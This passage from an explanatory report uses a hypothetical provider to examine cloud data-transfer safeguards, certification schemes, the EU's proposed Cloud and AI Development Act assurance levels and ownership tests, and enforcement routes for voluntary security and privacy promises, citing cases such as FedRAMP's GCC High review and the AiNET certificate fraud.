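The module is meant to help companies choose technical, contractual and organisational safeguards for a given transfer, and to standardise the documents that pass between provider and customer. The provider could use the same structure for many destinations, such as Singapore and India, but examining local law might lead to different safeguards for each, or to no transfer.

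At the start of 2026 the module was still a draft. A working group had reviewed the comments from a public consultation and was finalising the text for submission to the supervisory authority. The authority must then review it, the EDPB must give an opinion, and the Commission must decide whether to grant it general validity. Until these steps are complete, a German hospital cannot rely on adherence to the code as a legal basis for sending records to Columbus.

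EU Cloud CoC argues that companies need more than one transfer mechanism in case a court strikes one down. Many transfers to the United States rely on the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 arrangement under which American companies commit to a set of privacy principles, and its long-term future is uncertain. If a court struck down the framework for a flaw in its own terms, the module could serve as a backup. But if the court found that American surveillance law was incompatible with European rights, the same finding would count against transfers under the module.

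### A shared minimum or equivalent protection

The Forum and the EU disagree about how much protection personal data should have once it is sent abroad. The Forum's members look for a minimum that all of them can enforce, while the EU asks for protection "essentially equivalent" to its own. The EU's Court of Justice set that test for whole countries in 2015 and extended it to contracts and other safeguards in 2020.

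Supporters of the shared minimum think that, because governments are not going to adopt a single privacy law, it is better to agree on rules every participant can apply than to wait for agreement on stricter ones. The Global CBPR Forum says that, in preparing its revision, it surveyed members and associates to find out which of the proposed topics they could all enforce. *Unlocking global data privacy interoperability with CBPRs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the benefits for individuals: the same baseline under different legal systems, a right to see and correct their data, and an agent that investigates complaints. These can be a real improvement in a country with a weak privacy law.

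They can also argue that the EU's practice is inconsistent. A hospital may export records under standard contractual clauses without any outsider examining the recipient, yet it may not rely on a certificate from an agent that did examine it. If the aim is for foreign companies to handle data well, it seems odd to prefer a contractual promise that no outsider has checked.

The European side argues from the patient's position. German law gives her certain rights over her records, and she did not choose where the hospital's provider keeps its servers. If a lower standard were enough abroad, a provider could avoid some of its duties by moving the data, and patients would lose rights through a decision they had no part in. A minimum standard that every member can enforce will also tend towards that of the least demanding member. On this view, the contract is better than the certificate because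 the patient can enforce it, even if little was checked beforehand.

BBB National Programs' *CBPR 2.0* cites a study by the policy centre CIPL to argue that the gap with the GDPR is narrower than it seems. The study found that the revised rules are 72% aligned with the GDPR and the processor rules 75%. BBB National Programs sells these certifications as an accountability agent, and CIPL has long argued for giving them more weight. Even if the count is right, a percentage treats every requirement as equally important. For example, the revised rules require a way to withdraw consent when the company no longer needs the data for the original purpose, while the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time. A comparison by topic might count these as a match, even though only the GDPR would protect someone who changes her mind while the company still needs the data.

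The European argument is stronger on whether a certificate alone should permit a transfer, because people lose something if it does. The Forum's supporters are right that a contract nobody checks is weak protection in practice. Article 46(2)(f) addresses both concerns by requiring an outside assessment and an enforceable promise, but it covers only certifications that European authorities have approved. Meanwhile, Larkfield can combine the two informally by signing the standard clauses as its legal ground and showing the hospital its Global CBPR or PRP certificate as evidence that it can comply with them.

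### Access by governments

Like a contract, a certificate binds the company that holds it but not the government of the country where the company operates. If an American court orders Larkfield's parent to hand over files, an accountability agent's approval of Larkfield's privacy practices does not entitle Larkfield to refuse.

The Privacy Shield, an earlier transatlantic arrangement, failed because of this limit. Under it, American companies publicly certified that they followed a set of privacy principles, and the European Commission accepted this as a basis for transfers. The Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020, in *Schrems II*, because it found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court. It did not find that the companies had broken their promises. The 2023 framework became possible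 only after the US government had placed new limits on its intelligence agencies and created a body to hear complaints from Europeans.

The Court upheld standard contractual clauses in the same judgment, but an exporter that uses them has to examine the law of the destination country. If that law would defeat the clauses, the exporter must add protections or stop the transfer. A code or certification can help by requiring the provider to challenge doubtful orders to disclose data, tell the customer about orders where the law allows, and publish how many it receives. An assessor can check that the provider has the lawyers and procedures to do this.

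The best technical protection is encryption with keys that only the customer holds, because the provider then has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for the hospital's backup in Osaka but much less well for computing, since a processor normally needs readable data. In recommendations from 2021, the EDPB considered a cloud provider that needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access, and it could not think of any technical measure that would solve the problem. Larkfield's managed platform searches and sorts patient records all day, so the hospital's protection there depends on which governments can give Larkfield orders.

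## Certificates that depend on who controls the provider

Even if Larkfield's platform in Frankfurt passed every security test, an American court could still order Larkfield's American parent to hand over the hospital group's patient records. Some European governments therefore want certificates to cover both a provider's security and who controls it.

### Security and freedom from foreign control

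A provider can improve its technical security by changing its practices. If an auditor finds Larkfield's encryption too weak, Larkfield can install something stronger, and an auditor in any country can confirm the change. But freedom from foreign control depends on who owns the provider and which laws bind it. To gain that freedom, Larkfield would need its shareholders to sell the company or American legislators to change the law.

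The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is the law that comes up most often. It requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever the data are stored, if investigators have a warrant or a similar order. Providers can sometimes challenge an order, but not merely because the data are stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French approval.

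Larkfield can also move its disks and support staff to Germany, which limits who handles the data from day to day. But the parent would still own the German subsidiary and could give it orders.

Requirements about control are much harder to recognise across borders than requirements about security. A provider can usually satisfy several countries' security rules by following the strictest. But if Germany accepted only European-controlled providers and Japan accepted only Japanese-controlled ones, no company could satisfy both. Japan also couldn't simply recognise a German finding that a provider is free from non-European control. It would first have to decide that European control is acceptable, and auditors can't make that judgement about an ally.

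EU member states can accept one another's findings on who controls a provider if they agree to treat an owner from any member state as domestic. The EU has tried to write such a rule twice, first in a certification scheme and then in a separate law.

### The cloud scheme that stalled

In late 2019 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft a certification scheme for cloud services, the EUCS. ENISA published a first version in December 2020, using the three assurance levels of the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. "Basic" is meant to protect against simple, known risks, "substantial" against attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" against sophisticated attacks by well-resourced groups.

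France wanted the most demanding EUCS certificates to cover foreign control as well. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs a national scheme called SecNumCloud, which since March 2022 has required providers to have their head office in the EU and has capped non-EU shareholders' stakes at 24% each and 39% together. Later drafts of EUCS contained similar rules for these certificates. The drafts would have required a provider to have a European head office, have no controlling owner from outside the EU, and keep its customers' data in the EU.

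Such rules do not necessarily exclude American technology. In December 2025 ANSSI qualified a service that runs on Google's cloud software but is operated by S3NS, a company that the French defence group Thales controls. Whether this is independent enough depends on the threat. S3NS can refuse an American request for data that Google might have to obey, but it would have trouble keeping its software up to date if Google had to stop supplying it.

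Several governments, including those of the Netherlands and Ireland, opposed the ownership rules in EUCS. A March 2024 draft dropped the rules and would instead have required providers to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to them. Eighteen European companies, among them Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, called for the rules to return. In June, 26 industry groups asked for a scheme that did not discriminate against foreign providers. The member states could not agree, and the Commission did not adopt EUCS.

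The scheme was hard to agree on partly because it used one certificate to cover both a provider's security and its exposure to foreign governments. Under the ownership rules, a buyer could not have told whether a provider lacked the top certificate because its security was weak or because its parent was American. But dropping the rules would have let a provider hold the top certificate even if a foreign government had the power to demand its customers' files.

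In 2026 the Commission proposed separating technical certification from the question of who controls the provider. Its January bill, Cybersecurity Act 2, would reform technical certification and deal separately with risky suppliers of hardware and software. The Commission could designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, and the EU could then restrict suppliers that those countries control. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill dated 3 June, covers foreign control of cloud services. In it, the Commission argues that certification can address technical criteria but "is not suited for addressing sovereignty concerns". The Commission says work on EUCS will resume, with control left to a separate law.

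### The four Union assurance levels

The Cloud and AI Development Act would create four Union assurance levels, or grades of independence from foreign control, for cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Commission puts the criteria in an annex, which it would have to review at least every 18 months.

| Union assurance level | Who checks? | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Staff | Cybersecurity |
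|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider, then a national authority | Yes, unless its home country demands early reports of software flaws | Outside firms may give support from abroad, under safeguards | State-of-the-art standards |
| 2 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Yes, if its safeguards prevent foreign access and disruption | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | Certificate at "substantial" or higher |
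| 3 | As for level 2 | Only if the Commission has approved its home country | EU citizens, working in the EU | Certificate at "substantial" or higher |
| 4 | As for level 2 | No | EU citizens, working in the EU | Certificate at "high" |

At every level, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its equipment and customer data there, although customers can agree to some exceptions below level 4. From level 2 up, the provider must also list all its software components and ensure that no data from the service is used to train a foreign-operated AI system.

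"Control" in the bill means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies, so a stake of less than half can be enough. Auditors have to trace shareholdings to their ultimate owners and check who appoints the directors, who can veto strategic decisions, and whether a lender or a large customer has influence. If a European company owns 70% of a provider but an American investor with the other 30% can veto its budget, the auditors would have to judge whether the veto amounts to control.

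The certificates in the last column are meant to come from EUCS. Until it exists, providers can use national schemes, and where there is no national scheme they must show that they meet the highest standards under EU law. The Commission's list of evidence mentions a certificate from a national authority. France's SecNumCloud provides one, but C5 reports come from audit firms, so it is unclear whether Larkfield's would be enough.

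None of the levels covers hardware, so a level 4 service could run on American AI chips that might still be subject to American export rules.

### Who recognises a service

A provider applies to an authority in the member state where it has its main establishment. For level 1, it submits evidence and a statement that it meets the criteria. A small or medium-sized company's statement counts in every member state without a prior check. Larkfield's German subsidiary could not skip this check, however few people it employs, because the EU's definition of a small company counts the whole corporate group.

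For levels 2 to 4, the provider pays an independent auditor. The auditor must not have sold the provider related services in the previous year or audited it under the Act in the previous ten years, and the fee cannot depend on the result. A positive opinion goes to the national authority with all the supporting evidence. An auditor then reviews the opinion every year.

The authority has 60 days to assess the application. If it intends to recognise the service, it sends a draft decision and the evidence to the authorities of the other member states, which have another 60 days to object. If none of them objects, the service is recognised at that level throughout the EU. If the authority keeps its draft despite an objection, the objecting authority can refer the dispute to the Commission, whose decision is binding.

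This resembles the approval of the EU Cloud Code, except that the authorities would accept a finding about a particular service as well as the text of a code. If the German authority recognised a service at level 3, a French ministry could not reject it for failing the level 3 criteria, but the French authority could ask the German authority to investigate.

### How states decide which level a use needs

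A French ministry could, however, find that its work requires level 4. Member states would have to assess their public services within a year of the Act's entry into force and every two years after that. They would identify activities that matter for public order, in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence. For each, they would choose level 2, 3 or 4 after considering how sensitive the data are and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could cause. All other public bodies would use level 1.

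The criteria for each level would therefore be the same everywhere, but member states would carry out the assessments that determine which level to require, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. If Germany chose level 2 for hospital records and France chose level 3, the same Larkfield service might be open to a public hospital in Leipzig but not to one in Lille. The law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, warns of significant divergences of this kind. The Commission would prescribe a common method and could set the level itself if it found a state's choice inappropriate.

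A public body could depart from the required level if no suitable recognised service exists, if a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. If an assessment showed that a service had to move to another provider, the state would have up to twelve months to move it.

Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments but would not have to unless the Commission later required it. Whether the German hospital group would have to make one therefore depends partly on whether it counts as a public body. The Commission expects private buyers in regulated industries to copy public requirements, so the levels could spread well beyond government contracts.

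### The exception at level 3

A provider under foreign control can reach level 3 only if the Commission has approved the country that the control comes from. That country must meet six conditions:

- It has a relevant adequacy decision, meaning that the Commission has found its protection of personal data adequate.
- It cannot use its power over the provider in a way that conflicts with EU limits on foreign access to non-personal data.
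- It cannot make the provider degrade or interrupt its service, or apply sanctions that have no basis in European law.
- It does not impede the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its market open to European cloud services.
- It gives European-controlled cloud services equivalent access to its public contracts.

Even with a country's approval, a provider still needs an audit and must show that its owners cannot read customer data, disrupt the service or stop it from working properly.

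Under the exception, the Commission would recognise another country's laws and conduct rather than its certificates. FedRAMP certification, for example, would not help the United States meet the six conditions. The Commission would decide alone on the European side, though a committee of member states would vote on its draft. It would not need a treaty, although the last two conditions require something from the other country in return.

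The United States would have difficulty qualifying. Its adequacy decision covers only companies that join the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, and the Commission would have to consider whether that is enough for the service in question. The CLOUD Act raises doubts about whether the country meets the condition on access to data, and American sanctions law does the same for the condition on interruption. According to *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, the large American providers could not reach the top two levels without significant corporate restructuring. The article also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, conceded that this would be very difficult for US firms while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

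Other countries have better prospects. While preparing the bill, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which all have adequacy decisions. But all three also impose their own sanctions, which do not always match the EU's. If the Commission read the condition on sanctions strictly, it might have to reject close partners too.

Level 4 has no such exception. The Commission describes only levels 1 to 3 as compatible with staying engaged with international partners. The likely reason is that approval depends on another state's future behaviour. If an approved country passed a new surveillance law, the Commission would have to learn of it and adopt a decision withdrawing the approval, and customers might then need months to move. That delay might be tolerable for a tax office but not for a defence ministry in a crisis.

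### Larkfield at each level

**Level 1.** Larkfield's German subsidiary already has its establishment and data centre in the EU, but it would need to stop sending logs and usage data to Columbus because the location rule covers them too. A public hospital that wanted its backup in Osaka would have to ask for that explicitly. It is less clear whether engineers in Ohio could provide support. The bill permits outside firms abroad to do so, but it also requires customer data to remain in the EU, and European privacy regulators treat remote viewing as a transfer. Larkfield's safest course would be to let the Ohio engineers restart a server but not open a patient's file.

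Larkfield should be able to meet the rule on software flaws if independent sources confirm that American law does not require early reports to the government. The rule could be a serious obstacle for Huawei's European cloud business, whose services SCOPE Europe verified under the EU Cloud Code. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the government. If that duty applies to a Chinese-controlled cloud provider, the provider could hold a valid verification under the code and still fail to qualify for the lowest Union assurance level.

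At Level 2, Larkfield would have to bring all support and staff for the service into the EU, document its software, and have the source code of the security-relevant American components audited. It could not keep the backup in Osaka, because Level 2 requires the equipment to be in the EU even if the customer would accept another location.

Larkfield must also show that its measures prevent foreign access to customer data. Encryption with customer-held keys could do this for files stored on the bare machines, but not for the managed platform, which needs unencrypted data. William Fry's article treats level 2 as open to the large American providers, but an auditor who took the word "prevented" literally could fail the platform. Another auditor might accept a German management board with the right to refuse orders from Columbus. The difficulty of meeting level 2 will depend largely on how auditors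 and national authorities interpret "prevented".

Larkfield fails level 3 as long as the United States lacks the Commission's approval. If a Japanese company bought the whole group and the Commission had approved Japan, Larkfield would become eligible for a level 3 audit without any change to the Frankfurt machine hall. It would also need EU citizens in all the relevant jobs, so a Japanese engineer living in Frankfurt could not work on the service. If an American company then bought the group back, Larkfield would have to report the change and would probably lose the level.

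**Level 4.** Larkfield can't qualify with an American or Japanese owner. Its parent could sell the Frankfurt business to a German company and license the software to the buyer, an arrangement much like S3NS. That might satisfy level 3, which accepts foreign software if the provider has had it audited and has a plan for replacing it. Level 4 also requires that no foreign company effectively control the software's development, including maintenance and security fixes. The buyer would need its own developers and the right to develop the software independently.

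### Is the ownership test discriminatory?

The Commission first argues that Europe depends on foreign cloud providers. Three providers from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Foreign laws can compel those three companies to disclose data, and a foreign government could use them to interrupt a service or apply political pressure. The Commission adds that the providers' "sovereign" versions for European customers do not solve this, because foreign laws still apply to them.

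The market figures show how much damage an interruption could do, but not how likely one is, and there are few public examples. After the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had not suspended its services to the court. The case worried European governments because the sanctions were lawful in the United States, and a provider with perfect security would have faced the same pressure.

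Industry critics object that a provider could match a European rival on every security control and still lose the contract because of who owns it. This objection has a basis in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds the EU, the United States and Japan and forbids governments to treat a locally established supplier less favourably because of its foreign ownership. Levels 3 and 4 do this, but the Commission relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order.

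Whether the test is lawful may therefore depend on whether it is necessary. Critics can argue that level 2 already requires a foreign-controlled provider to prevent access and disruption. If those safeguards work, the ban at level 4 seems unnecessary, and if they don't, level 2 provides less protection than intended. The Commission can reasonably answer that safeguards reduce the risk without removing it, and that the remaining risk is acceptable for school timetables but not for military plans. This difference is why the Act has states assess each use before they choose a level.

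The conditions on market access in the level 3 exception are harder to defend on this ground. A country might have no legal means of reaching European data and still fail to qualify because it closes its own public contracts to European providers. Reciprocity may be sensible trade policy, but it doesn't protect a patient's records. The bill also aims to increase European providers' market share by 2035, which gives critics another reason to suspect protectionism.

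The critics' case is weaker against the bill as a whole, because the lower levels leave much of the market open. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the approach as risk-based and procurement-driven rather than as an exclusion of non-EU providers. William Fry's article, reprinted on Mondaq, reports the Commission's working assumption that level 4 would cover about 1% of workloads, but states have not yet made their assessments, so the real share could be larger. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* argues for rules that strengthen security without weakening competition or global integration. These law firms advise companies the rules would affect, but the text of the bill supports their description of the lower levels.

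Those who want stricter rules reply that a provider's ownership does affect its exposure to foreign orders. They consider the bill too lenient because a provider that remains subject to such orders can still call its service "Union assurance level 2", and buyers may think the label means more than it does.

European ownership does not fully protect data from foreign orders either. In 2025 a Canadian court upheld an order requiring the French provider OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to hand over data held outside Canada. OVHcloud contested the order. To address this problem, the Commission's criteria require a European provider with a foreign subsidiary to keep the two legally, technically and organisationally separate from level 2 upwards. An auditor can check whether the subsidiary's staff have passwords for the European systems, but can less easily predict whether a foreign court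 will respect the separation.

Eurosmart (2026), a trade association for the digital security industry, wants both recognised services and approved countries to be reassessed regularly, since ownership, supply chains and politics can all change. The bill already provides for yearly reviews of audited services. It sets no timetable for reviewing approved countries, and the Commission would act when information showed that a country no longer met the conditions. A fixed review schedule would make it harder for the Commission to ignore an awkward change in an ally's law.

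Parliament and the Council of member states can still change all of this, and they decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Covington's lawyers expect the assurance levels to be one of the main points of conflict in the negotiations. The Commission's text would apply a year after it enters into force. Covington also warns that public authorities may delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need, so Larkfield could lose German business before any auditor has examined its ownership.

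## How a voluntary promise is enforced

A German buyer that has read all of Larkfield's papers still depends on Larkfield keeping its promises between audits. Suppose Larkfield has promised the hospital group, under the EU Cloud Code, to cancel a departing administrator's access within a day. Its Osaka subsidiary leaves a former administrator's password working for seven months, and the administrator uses it to read patient backups.

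Enforcing the promise takes four steps: someone has to detect the breach, confirm it, penalize Larkfield, and tell the people who relied on the promise. The evidence is in a log in Osaka, where Larkfield's staff are most likely to notice it. SCOPE Europe can decide that Larkfield broke the code, but it works mainly from documents and a yearly sample. A German authority can decide that the same conduct violated the GDPR, and it can fine the German subsidiary far more easily than the Japanese one. The GDPR requires Larkfield, as a processor, to tell the hospital about the breach. Unless a contract requires it, nobody has to tell the Japanese insurer, whose files may be protected by the same access controls.

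| Route | Who usually detects the breach? | Who decides? | Cost to the provider | Who finds out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from a code | The monitoring body or a complainant | The monitoring body | Loss of the code's mark | The data-protection authority, and anyone who checks the register |
| Withdrawal of a certificate | The assessor | The assessor | Loss of the certificate | Anyone who asks about its status |
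| Contract claim | The customer | A court or arbitrator | Damages, often capped | The parties, and the public if there is a published judgment |
| Loss of public contracts | The agency or a government programme | The agency | Lost revenue | Other agencies, if they share information |
| Fraud or false-claims case | A whistleblower or investigator | A court, unless the parties settle | Repayment, penalties and sometimes prison | The public |
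| Deceptive-practice case | A consumer regulator | The regulator or a court | An order, with fines for breaking it | The public |

### Exclusion and withdrawal

When a monitoring body suspends or excludes a provider, Article 41 of the GDPR requires it to report the action and its reasons to the data-protection authority. SCOPE Europe is not known to have excluded any cloud service. Its news list includes new adherences, anniversaries and conference panels, but no sanctions. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because few organisations publicise problems at the companies that pay them. A provider in difficulty could also let its yearly verification expire, which would leave no public finding against it.

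For management systems such as ISO/IEC 27001, an assessor normally suspends a certificate before withdrawing it. The suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company still hasn't fixed the problem by then, the assessor withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The assessor must give the certificate's correct status to anyone who asks, but doesn't have to contact the company's customers, so the insurer in Osaka might not learn of a suspension unless it asked.

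There is no prominent cloud case of withdrawal either, but there is a Japanese one involving personal data. In 2014 an engineer working for a contractor copied the records of tens of millions of customers of Benesse, an education company, and sold them. That November JIPDEC, now Japan's accountability agent, cancelled Benesse's PrivacyMark, a national privacy certificate. JIPDEC had not discovered the theft. Benesse had announced it in July, after customers began receiving advertising from a company they had never dealt with.

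A company can also lose a certificate because its certifier failed. Under the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) and Global Privacy Recognition for Processors (PRP)*, the certificates that an accountability agent issued in a member's territory end when the agent loses recognition there. The Forum must publish the decision within 30 days. If a government leaves the Forum, its agents get two months' notice and the certificates end too. Larkfield could lose its processor certificate without having broken any rule. Members have a reason to hesitate before removing a careless agent, because removal harms blameless companies.

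### Contract claims

In March 2021 a fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg. One customer had paid for backups that its contract described as physically isolated from its server, but OVHcloud had kept them in the same building and they burned too. In 2023 a commercial court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to pay the customer about €100,000.

The customer could point to a promise in its own contract and a loss it could measure. The hospital would have more trouble, because the harm from a stranger reading patient records is hard to value in money, and cloud contracts commonly cap damages at a certain number of months' fees. It can at least sue over the password, since the EU Cloud Code obliges providers to put similar protections into their contracts. A customer that had only seen an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate on Larkfield's website would have a weaker claim.

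If Larkfield's German subsidiary couldn't pay, the hospital would have to collect from the parent in Ohio, provided the parent was also liable. American courts don't automatically enforce German judgments. Arbitration often works better across borders because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. The hospital has to agree on arbitration with Larkfield, normally when they sign the contract.

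### Loss of public contracts

Governments can refuse to buy from a provider that fails a security review, and this threat may matter more to a large provider than any fine. In the best-documented cloud case, however, the government was unwilling to refuse. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained internal records of FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data.

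FedRAMP began the review in 2020 and asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data moving between servers. It spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions without getting the detail it wanted. In October 2023 it told Microsoft it was ending the process. A new team restarted the review the next year and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised the service on 26 December 2024, with a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

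FedRAMP approved GCC High mainly because agencies could use it while the review was still under way. The Justice Department had deployed it in 2020 and others had followed, so a refusal would have disrupted all of them. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that its authorised products meet the requirements. Even if Microsoft is right about the diagrams, the reviewers treated the number of existing users as an argument for approval. This is a problem for enforcement because a provider whose service is widely used before the review ends is less likely to be refused.

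The public record contains no prominent case of a government cancelling a large cloud contract because a provider's certificate proved false, though less prominent cases may exist.

### Fraud and false-claims cases

The US False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. These suits, called *qui tam* cases, give engineers a financial reason to report fraud that an auditor may never see. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites a Justice Department count of more than 780 new *qui tam* cases across all government spending between October 2025 and April 2026.

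The clearest case of a false certificate involves AiNET, a data-centre company in Maryland that won a contract with the SEC, the American securities regulator. According to the Justice Department's account of the indictment, AiNET's chief executive created an entity called Uptime Council and drafted letters in which it certified the data centre at Tier IV, the highest rating for reliability, availability and security. Data Center Dynamics' *IT firm boss charged with fraud over false data center Tier IV* identifies the similarly named Uptime Institute as the real administrator of the rating. The SEC paid AiNET about $10.7 million between 2012 and 2018.

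The government alleged that Uptime Council was not an operating company and had never inspected the site, according to NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims*. In January 2026, prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case in return for $1 million in restitution, a $500,000 penalty and 150 hours of community service (SEC OIG, *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC*, 2026). The company and its former chief executive also agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle the civil claims. GRC Report, a compliance news site, dates that settlement to 24 August. The claims remain allegations because they were settled before trial. The SEC accepted an updated letter from the same certifier five years after the first, and asking for the inspection report might have exposed the problem within a week.

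A provider can also deceive a real assessor. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted a former Accenture manager for major government fraud, wire fraud and obstruction of a federal audit, according to Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*. Prosecutors allege that she misrepresented a cloud platform's security to agencies, hid flaws from its assessors, and told colleagues to conceal the true state of the system during demonstrations. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) places the alleged conduct between March 2020 and November 2021. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, says it brought the matter to the government itself, so the company, rather than the audit, seems to have found the problem.

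The government can bring a civil case even when no one has forged a certificate. The Justice Department also settled with Aero Turbine, a defence contractor that claimed payment on an Air Force contract while allegedly lacking some of the security controls the contract required.

The False Claims Act protects only the US government. If Larkfield lied to the German ministry, German prosecutors could use ordinary fraud law, but German law does not offer a whistleblower a share of the money. EU law does protect whistleblowers from retaliation, so the Osaka engineer's colleague in Frankfurt would have less reason to stay silent.

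### Deceptive-practice cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, and a false statement about a voluntary programme counts as deception. The FTC can therefore enforce a promise that no law required the company to make. It can also act when the people harmed are abroad, if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States.

The FTC used this power against RagingWire, a data-centre operator that later became NTT Global Data Centers Americas. FTC (2020) alleged that the company claimed to take part in the Privacy Shield, the earlier framework for European data, although its certification had lapsed in January 2018. The US Department of Commerce, which ran the framework, twice asked the company to renew its certification or remove the claim. The company did neither until the FTC contacted it in October 2018, according to Infosecurity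 Magazine's *NTT Data Center Subsidiary Settles with FTC in Privacy Spat*. The department had therefore detected the breach months earlier but could not make the company act.

The FTC settlement bars RagingWire from misrepresenting its participation in programmes such as the Privacy Shield, and required it to hire an outside assessor if it wanted to rejoin the Privacy Shield. Customers received nothing, although Commissioner Rohit Chopra wanted those who had signed contracts during the deception to be able to renegotiate or leave, according to the law firm WSGR. His proposal would have helped, for example, a customer that chose RagingWire because of the false claim and still had three years left on its contract. The majority answered that the order was already stricter than those in earlier Privacy Shield cases.

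### What a code changes when a regulator sets a fine

Following an approved code does not protect Larkfield from a fine, but Article 83 of the GDPR requires authorities to take it into account. Under the EDPB's guidelines on calculating fines, following the code may lower the fine, and failing to follow it may raise the fine if the failure is directly relevant to the infringement, as it would be with the Osaka password. Earlier guidance that the EDPB endorsed lets an authority leave the matter to the monitoring body if that body's sanctions are strong enough.

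For a security failure, the maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of the whole corporate group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's group had a turnover of €3 billion a year, a German authority could fine the German subsidiary up to €60 million, and the business in Ohio would bear part of that cost without an American court having to enforce the fine.

The monitoring body faces the same maximum fine if it fails to act against a provider when required, and the authority must revoke its accreditation if the body no longer meets the conditions for it. A €10 million fine would probably ruin a small company such as SCOPE Europe. Both threats are weaker in practice than on paper, because no fine on a monitoring body is publicly known and revocation would also hurt the code's innocent members.

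### How privacy authorities help one another

A regulator in Britain needs help to obtain evidence located in Japan. Under the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement (Global CAPE), a participating authority can send a request for assistance to a named contact in the other country, for example to obtain a door log or refer a complaint. Authorities can also run parallel or joint investigations. The receiving authority decides whether to help, and sharing information is voluntary under the Global CBPR Forum's rules.

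By April 2024, Global CAPE had 27 participating authorities in 11 jurisdictions, after authorities from Bermuda, Dubai's financial centre and the United Kingdom joined (Global CBPR Forum, 2024). None of the 11 jurisdictions was in the EU, so a German authority could not use the arrangement to get the Osaka log. Within the EU, Article 61 of the GDPR requires authorities to help each other and gives them a month to respond.

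Regulators have used an older APEC arrangement on the same model. In 2015 hackers stole data from about 36 million accounts at Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating site for people seeking affairs. The Canadian and Australian privacy commissioners investigated jointly under that arrangement and exchanged information with the FTC. They found that the company had made up the "trusted security award" displayed on the site's home page.

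Larkfield's processor certificate is harder to enforce than the certificate for controllers. The Forum acknowledges in its rules that authorities in some member countries may be unable to act directly against a processor. Those authorities may have to pursue the insurer for choosing Larkfield badly, or rely on the accountability agent to enforce its contract with Larkfield.

### Who pays the assessor

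Several of these routes depend on an assessor who finds faults and reports them. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, by Benjamin Edelman, then an economist at Harvard, tested whether certified companies were more trustworthy. Edelman compared holders of TRUSTe's privacy seal with other sites in a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which checked whether sites sent spam or distributed unwanted software. By these ratings, 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones.

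Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A seal is most useful to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, and a certifier that checks little will certify it. The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. But his data date from 2006, and TRUSTe's seal covered privacy policies, while the SiteAdvisor ratings he compared it with measured spam and harmful downloads. A compute provider's buyers are also better informed than web visitors. Nearly every large provider holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, so the certificate is unlikely to attract mainly bad providers, but it also does little to help buyers tell large providers apart.

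The FTC brought a case against TRUSTe over more than 1,000 skipped yearly checks on seal holders, which fits the view that the certifier was lax. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each skipped check. It stayed in the market, and in 2024 the Global CBPR Forum approved it as an accountability agent.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the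 second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

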